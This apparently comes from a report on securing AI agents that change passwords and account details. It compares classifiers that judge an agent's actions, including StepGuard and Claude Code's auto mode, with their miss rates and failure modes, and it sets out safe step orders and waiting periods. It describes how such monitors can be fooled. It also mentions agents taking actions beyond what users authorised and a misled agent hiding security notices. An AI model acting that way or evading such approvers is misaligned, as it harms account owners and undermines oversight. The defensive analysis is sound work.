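Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report error rates in *StepGuard* for a small model that judges each tool call before it runs. They trained it partly on pairs of histories that were identical until one step, where the agent acted harmfully in one and safely in the other. These pairs teach the model to judge the action itself. Separate examples of harmless work with the same tools keep it from flagging a call merely because attackers also use that tool.

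StepGuard classified 84.8% of individual actions correctly across two benchmarks, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. When StepGuard guarded an agent, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. Compared with the unguarded agent, the average attack success rate fell by 77.3%, while task completion fell by 2.8 percentage points.

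An approver can allow an unsafe action or block a safe one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. In a comparison of training methods, the final version of StepGuard missed 13.6% of unsafe actions and blocked 21.6% of safe ones. In another comparison, AgentDoG, a competing model, missed 1.2% of unsafe actions but blocked 73.5% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test StepGuard against attackers who adapt to it, and that it offers no formal guarantee.

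Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approver, has now replaced most permission prompts for many users. In Anthropic's original description, its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for an action, and removes the tools' output so that injected text does not reach the classifier. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those.

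| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 commands from the study of human testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before improvements | 12% |
| The same, after improvements | 7% |

The first two rows describe the original version. Its true miss rate for that kind of error could easily be between about 9% and 30%, because the sample had only 52 actions. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%.

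In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not clearly permit deleting its history. A classifier could make the same mistake with account changes by treating "Sort out my shop account" as permission to replace the recovery address. With a signed approval of the exact new address, there is no need to interpret whether the user agreed to the change.

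In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without an approver, so the result shows little about what the approver adds. Auto mode did far better than people on the commands in the tester study, blocking 800 that a tester approved and allowing only six that a tester refused.

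Auto mode also has a fixed limit of three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, after which it returns to asking the user. The automatic limit in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations refused further requests instead. This is safer for an account, because an attacker shouldn't be able to shift the decision to the user by provoking enough refusals.

### Should a model decide who gets access?

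DePriest states 1Password's position as "LLMs are not authorization engines". In his view, a model can help work out what a user wants, but predictable rules have to determine whether access is granted. In Google's Beyond Zero, an AI "reasoning engine" allows each action, denies it or issues a challenge, such as touching a security key, taking a selfie or getting a manager's approval.

Valente and Zalewski argue that fixed rules cannot anticipate everything that happens in a large company. In one of their examples, an attacker buys a contractor's stolen credentials and starts opening documents. The credentials are valid, but the documents have nothing to do with the contractor's work. The engine can detect this mismatch and require the documents' owner to approve the access. No one could write a rule for every such mismatch, and agents act too often for people to review every action.

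The two positions overlap, because Valente and Zalewski keep fixed rules as a "floor" beneath the engine. Whether the floor protects an account depends on how a company combines the two. Let G mean that the fixed rules allow a change, C that the owner has confirmed it and M that the model approves. One design is

allow ⇔ G ∧ C ∧ M

Here the model can only refuse, so an attacker who fools it still needs the owner's confirmation. Another design lets the model excuse the owner from confirming:

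allow ⇔ G ∧ (C ∨ M)

An attacker who fools this model no longer needs the owner's approval. Beyond Zero mostly uses the engine to add obstacles, but Valente and Zalewski also envisage dropping the security-key touch when the same person appears at the usual time and place. A misled agent in the owner's browser could easily meet those conditions.

Silverlock regards his model as compatible with Google's, but he would focus on limiting what an agent can do, which leaves the reasoning engine less to evaluate.

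Neither company has shown by experiment that its approach is better. Valente and Zalewski give scenarios but no measurements, and Google's *Going Beyond Zero* leaves implementation data for later papers. DePriest's article is a statement of principles from a company that sells rule-based access.

For routine programming commands, the evidence favours approval by a model over approval by a person who sees hundreds of prompts. That evidence doesn't apply well to changing a recovery address, because such changes are rare and hard to reverse, and the account owner usually knows more about them than any model does. Fixed rules can require the owner's confirmation without having to interpret anything, so 1Password has the better argument here. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its own product and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

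## Verifying a password change before and after it is made

An owner can approve the correct password change and still lose access to her account, because the program has to update the password both on the website and in the vault, and no single operation does both. If the program stops after updating the website but before updating the vault, the website accepts only the new password while the vault holds only the old one. Apple and Google have both built features that change passwords for their users, and both have to handle this problem.

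### What Apple and Google have documented

Apple announced automatic password changes in June 2026 but withdrew them before release. Miller (2026) reports in *Apple says two iOS 27 features aren't coming until a 'future software update'* that beta testers noticed the option had disappeared from the fifth beta of iOS 27, and that Apple confirmed on its website in September that the feature would come in a later update. Apple gave no reason. In *Apple stelt handige Wachtwoorden-functie van iOS 27 uit*, iCulture suspects poor quality, because its writers found that the beta version failed too often.

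It is unclear whether the feature has returned. Finance.ua's *Почему миллионы iPhone не получат обновления iOS 27.1* reported that macOS 27.2 would include it. But Mint's *What's new in iOS 27.2* lists only one of the two features Apple had postponed, suggestions in Messages. International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 2 With Smarter Siri AI* doesn't mention password changes either.

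Chrome's current feature dates from May 2025, when Google promised that the browser would generate a strong new password and make the change for the user on supported websites, according to The Hacker News' *Auto-Change Compromised Passwords* (2025). Google describes the feature in a help page, *Automated password change*, and in advice to web developers, *Optimizations for Automated Password Change*. The table compares it with Apple's beta.

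| | Apple's beta | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A batch of changes, and temporary access to verification codes | A change to one account, offered when she signs in with a compromised password |
| Which accounts qualify | Those the app lists beforehand | A limited number of English-language sites, for adults in the US who sync Chrome |
| Where the model runs | On the device and on Apple's servers | Not documented |
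| When the vault receives the new password | At the end, according to press descriptions | After the process is done |
| What happens after a failure | Not documented | Not documented |

Tom's Guide's *iOS 27's new AI feature will automatically fix your weak passwords* describes how a user approved password changes in Apple's Passwords app. She opened the app with a face or fingerprint scan, tapped "Fix Passwords", and then temporarily allowed the app to read her verification codes. iCulture's *Wachtwoorden-app in iOS 27 gaat voor jou je onveilige wachtwoorden fixen* explains that the app offered to change only passwords on sites where it could automate the whole process.

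The app needs access to verification codes because many websites ask for one at login, but this is a broad permission. Wang and colleagues found that emailed codes or links alone were enough to get into most of the sites they studied. It would be safer to release only the codes from the site whose password the app is changing. Apple has not said whether its app does this.

Apple processes some AI requests on the device and sends harder ones to its own servers, called Private Cloud Compute, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence can now replace weak passwords without user intervention*. Apple has not specified which parts of a password change run where. According to Google's help page, Google processes the address, title and content of the web page. By default, Google may also use consumers' data to improve its AI models, and human reviewers may read it. A settings page often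 shows the owner's email address and phone number, so the data may include these details even if no password is on the page.

heise online's *Apple's Passwords App Becomes Agentic* expressed the hope that Apple would publish documentation to help security researchers examine the feature. Such documentation would need to cover what else the agent can do once it has signed in. A commenter on MacRumors' forum asked what would stop the agent from doing something other than changing the password, and neither company has published an answer.

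### What users found in the beta

Few people have published results, and all the results come from test versions of Apple's feature. Tsai (2026), in *Agentic Password Updates*, quotes two reviewers from the website Six Colors. Dan Moren let the app try the 18 passwords it had offered to change, and it changed five (28%). Jason Snell had a success rate of about 8%. For an anonymous member of the MacRumors forum, the app changed 10 of 15 passwords (67%) but failed at Delta, Ticketmaster, Xfinity and Zillow. The three had different accounts, so their results may depend as much on the websites as on the app. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Chrome's feature.

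These figures measure how often the app finished changing a password, but the risk to an account depends on how the app failed. If the app gave up before submitting anything, the old password still worked and the user lost a few minutes. None of the three remarks mentions a lockout, but they also don't describe the state of the accounts where the change failed. A useful test would count the accounts where the vault no longer held a working password.

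An agent that changed passwords reliably could prevent more account thefts than it caused, because people who put off changing them keep using passwords that thieves already have. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple's Passwords app will soon let you automatically update passwords*, written for journalists, calls replacing old passwords a headache for anyone new to a password manager.

### A safe order of steps

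The seven-step sequence below is an illustration, not Apple's or Google's design. A model may navigate the website's pages, but ordinary code carries out each step.

1. Take the website's address from the vault and check that the browser is connected to it, as a credential broker does before it fills in a login.
2. Generate the new password with a random number generator.
3. Save it in the vault as pending, beside the old one, and read it back to make sure that the save worked.
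4. Ask the owner, in a trusted prompt, to approve a new password for this account on this site.
5. Submit the change once.
6. Sign in with the new password in a fresh session, which does not share the first session's token.
7. Retire the old password, so that the vault no longer offers it.

The order matters because the program cannot see the exact moment at which the website switches passwords. Let s be the password that the website accepts and V the set of passwords that the vault holds for the account. The owner can sign in from her vault as long as

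s ∈ V

where ∈ means "is in". Submitting the form may change s from the old password to the new one, and the program learns the result only afterwards, if at all. Both passwords therefore have to be in V before the program submits anything, and they have to stay there until it knows which one works:

V = {old} → {old, new} → {new}

Two simpler orders each fail in one case.

| Order | Program stops just after the site accepts the new password | Site rejects the new password |
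|---|---|---|
| Submit, then save | Vault holds only the old password: lockout | Vault holds the old password: safe |
| Overwrite the old password, then submit | Vault holds the new password: safe | Vault holds only the new password: lockout |
| Save as pending, submit, test, retire | Vault holds both: safe | Vault holds both: safe |

Google's advice to developers puts saving last, which seems to match the order in the top row. Chrome may well keep an earlier copy, but Google doesn't describe one. Google also lets the user cancel during the change but doesn't explain what happens if she cancels just after the website has accepted the new password, which would affect the vault in the same way as a crash.

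A crash at that moment is unlikely for any one user, but a popular browser makes many password changes. Suppose five seconds pass between acceptance and saving, and a browser crashes or closes unexpectedly once in every 50 hours of use. One change in 36,000, or about 280 in ten million, would then be interrupted before the browser saved the new password. Saving the password first prevents these lockouts and requires only one extra write to the vault.

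Saving can also fail without a crash. Tsai quotes a user who still saw Safari fail to save some generated passwords, so step 3 reads the password back. If the owner uses several devices, the program should also wait until the pending password has reached the vault's server. Otherwise the only copy is lost if the phone making the change breaks partway through.

### When a step fails

| Step | Possible failure | Password that works | Safe response |
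|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the address | The browser is on another site | Old | Stop |
| 2. Generate | The page gives wrong rules for passwords | Old | Refuse weak rules |
| 3. Save as pending | The vault cannot store the password | Old | Stop |
| 4. Get approval | The owner refuses or does not answer | Old | Delete the pending password |
| 5. Submit | The connection drops before the site replies | Old or new | Keep both and go to step 6 |
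| 6. Test | The site refuses the login or asks for more proof | Old, new or neither | Keep both and ask the owner |
| 7. Retire | The program stops first | New | Finish when it restarts |

Failures in the first four steps are harmless as long as the program stops, because the website has not yet received anything. The exception is a bad rule in step 2. Websites often set a minimum length or require certain characters, and the generator must follow these rules, but they come from a web page that an attacker may have altered. If a page limits passwords to four digits, the code should refuse and leave the decision to the owner. Setting a fixed minimum strength in the generator ensures this, whether or not the page is genuine.

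Step 5 needs the most care. Suppose that the website accepts the new password but the connection drops before its reply arrives. A program that simply tries again will enter the old password in the "current password" field, and the website will reject it. The program may then conclude that the change has failed and delete the pending password, which is now the only one that works. It should never resubmit after an unclear result. It should find out which password the site accepts, and it needs at most two login attempts to do so:

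| New password | Old password | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Not tried yet | Continues to step 7 |
| Rejected | Accepted | Keeps the old password and reports that the change failed |
| Rejected | Rejected | Keeps both and asks the owner to take over |
| No clear answer | Not tried yet | Keeps both and tries again later |

Most websites won't block an account after two failed attempts. "No clear answer" covers a site that is down or one that requires a puzzle solution or code the program cannot supply.

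The test in step 6 has to use a fresh session because the session in which the agent made the change usually stays open whether or not the password changed. A message such as "Your password has been updated" is weak evidence, since the website may have queued the change and then dropped it, or the model may have misread the page. A successful login at the genuine address is much better evidence because it uses the same check that the owner will face next time.

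The test can also reveal that the website has silently altered a password. Some sites cut a long password to a maximum length when they save it but not when someone logs in. The site then accepts neither the old password nor the new one, so s is not in V even though the program followed the right order. The program should therefore keep the original session open until the test succeeds. The owner may be able to use that session to set a shorter password. If that fails, she has to reset the password by email.

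If thieves have the old password, it is also useful for the program to try signing in with it. One failed login shows that the site has stopped accepting the stolen password.

If the program cannot finish changing a password, the owner should be able to finish the change by hand. Google's *Fix your passwords in Chrome with a single tap* describes an earlier version of Chrome's password-change feature, built on Google Assistant, that let the user do this. The owner can take over safely only if the vault shows both the old and new passwords and marks which one is pending.

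### The standard address for changing passwords

Much of what a model does in a password change is to search for the right page. A web standard reduces this work. A website that supports it answers at the address

`/.well-known/change-password`

on its own domain and redirects the browser to its password form. Google's advice is to make the redirect temporary, since the form may move, and never to put the form at the standard address itself. If the user is not signed in, the redirect can lead to the login page first. Code can build the address from the vault entry, so neither a search result nor a link in an email has any influence on where the browser starts. The program still has to check the address where the redirect ends.

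Tsai points out that this address only gives the model a place to start and is not an interface for changing a password. He also doubts that enough websites support it. On a site that doesn't, an agent would have to start at the home page and look for the password change page.

Websites can also label the form's fields. Google asks developers to mark the field for the existing password as `current-password` and the field for the new one as `new-password`. With these labels, ordinary code can fill in the form without a model having to work out which field is which.

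A dedicated interface would replace the form altogether. The website would offer one operation for programs, with named arguments and a fixed list of answers:

```
change_password(account, current, new, request_id)
    returns  changed, or rejected with a reason

status(request_id)
    returns  changed or not_changed
```

| Decision | Ordinary form | Standard address and labelled fields | Dedicated interface |
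|---|---|---|---|
| Where to make the change | Model searches the site | Site redirects the browser | Fixed address |
| Where the new password goes | Model reads the page | Code reads the label | Named argument |
| Whether the change succeeded | Model reads a message | Model reads a message | Code reads the answer |

The request number makes a crash much easier to handle, because the program looks up the status of that request when it restarts instead of trying passwords until one works. The interface also has no operation for changing a recovery email or placing an order. A website could also issue a token valid only for `change_password`.

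Apple's *Password security recommendations* describes a similar feature that already exists for apps, an extension that developers can add on iPhones, iPads and the Vision Pro headset. When a user chooses to upgrade a weak password, the operating system generates the new one, following any rules the app supplies, and the extension can ask the user for a second factor before the change. Apple's description doesn't mention a language model. The extension can also switch an account from a password to Sign in with Apple, and the system deletes the old password only after the switch has succeeded, as recommended above.

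A dedicated interface requires each service to build its part. A model that operates ordinary web pages can try any website, which is presumably why Apple chose that method for iOS 27, but the success rates in the beta suggest that it often fails. A sensible program would use a dedicated interface where one exists, then labelled forms, and a model only on sites with neither. The test login is still worth making, because even a dedicated interface can return the wrong answer.

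### After a wrong approval

A change can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the user in the earlier example approved the recovery address in Anna's message, and the address belonged to the thief. The service can still limit the damage with four measures that work even if nobody judged the request correctly.

A notice to the old address lets the owner know what has happened. NIST's guidelines on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, require a service to notify the account holder after an account recovery. They also require recovery codes to expire within ten minutes if sent by text message and within 24 hours if sent by email. An agent with access to the owner's mailbox could archive the notice by mistake or delete it on an attacker's instructions, so the service should also notify her by a route the agent cannot reach, such as her phone.

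A waiting period gives her time to respond. During it, password resets continue to go to the old address, and the owner can cancel the change. How long it should last depends on how quickly people read their notices. If the time until an owner reads one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m hours, the chance that she reads it within a waiting period of W hours is

P = 1 − e^(−W/m)

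With an assumed mean of 12 hours, the chances are as follows.

| Waiting period | Owner reads the notice in time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 24 hours | 86% |
| 72 hours | 99.8% |

The one-hour wait in Apple's Stolen Device Protection is reasonable for a stolen phone, because the owner usually notices the loss without needing an alert. An hour would be too short if somebody on another continent changed the owner's recovery address while she was asleep.

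A leaked password should be replaced without a waiting period, since the thief can use the old one until the change takes effect. A new password can take effect at once as long as changes to the recovery address have to wait, because the owner can then use the old address to reset a password that the agent or an attacker has set.

Limiting how many passwords the program changes at a time keeps one fault from affecting many accounts. Apple's beta offered to fix a whole list of passwords after one approval. If the program works through such a list one account at a time and stops at the first unclear result, at most one account is in doubt, whereas changing 40 accounts at once could leave all 40 in doubt. A daily limit also helps against faults that take longer to appear. With a limit of five changes a day, an owner who notices a problem after two days has at most ten accounts to repair. But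 replacing 40 leaked passwords would then take eight days, so she should be able to put her bank first.

A commenter on Tsai's post argued that automatic password changes are not very dangerous as long as they don't lock people out of the email account that all their other accounts are tied to. An agent should therefore leave that account's password alone, or change it only while the owner is present and has tested another way in.

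A service can easily offer to undo a change of recovery address, because it can keep the old address on record. But the undo link in the notice sent to the old address is itself a credential. If the owner changed her recovery address because a thief had broken into her old mailbox, the thief receives the notice and can reverse the change. A safer link would freeze the account and any unfinished changes, and the service would ask for further proof before restoring either address. A thief could then use the link to freeze the account, but not to take it over.

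If the old password has leaked, restoring it is not a safe way to undo a password change, because the thief still knows it. The owner may also have used it on other sites, where it will work until she changes it. A new password doesn't necessarily end open sessions, so the owner should sign out all other devices after the change. These steps can't recover anything a thief copied while signed in.

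### What delays cost people who are locked out

A waiting period delays honest owners as well as thieves, and there are usually many more honest owners. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests to replace a recovery address, ten of them from thieves, and owners read their notices as quickly as in the table above. A 24-hour delay stops between eight and nine of the thefts on average and makes honest owners wait a total of 990 days. Extending it to 72 hours stops one or two more thefts and adds 1,980 days of waiting. The longer delay may be hard to justify for a photo account, but probably not for an account that controls someone's savings.

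The service can waive the wait for anyone who confirms the change from an existing contact, which covers most people. Only people who have lost every contact on record still have to wait. They need help most, but they are also the hardest to tell apart from impostors, so shortening the delay for them also shortens it for thieves. An owner can avoid this by setting up a backup way to get in beforehand, such as a recovery code on paper or a relative who can vouch for her. A password manager could reasonably require such a backup before it lets an agent change anything.
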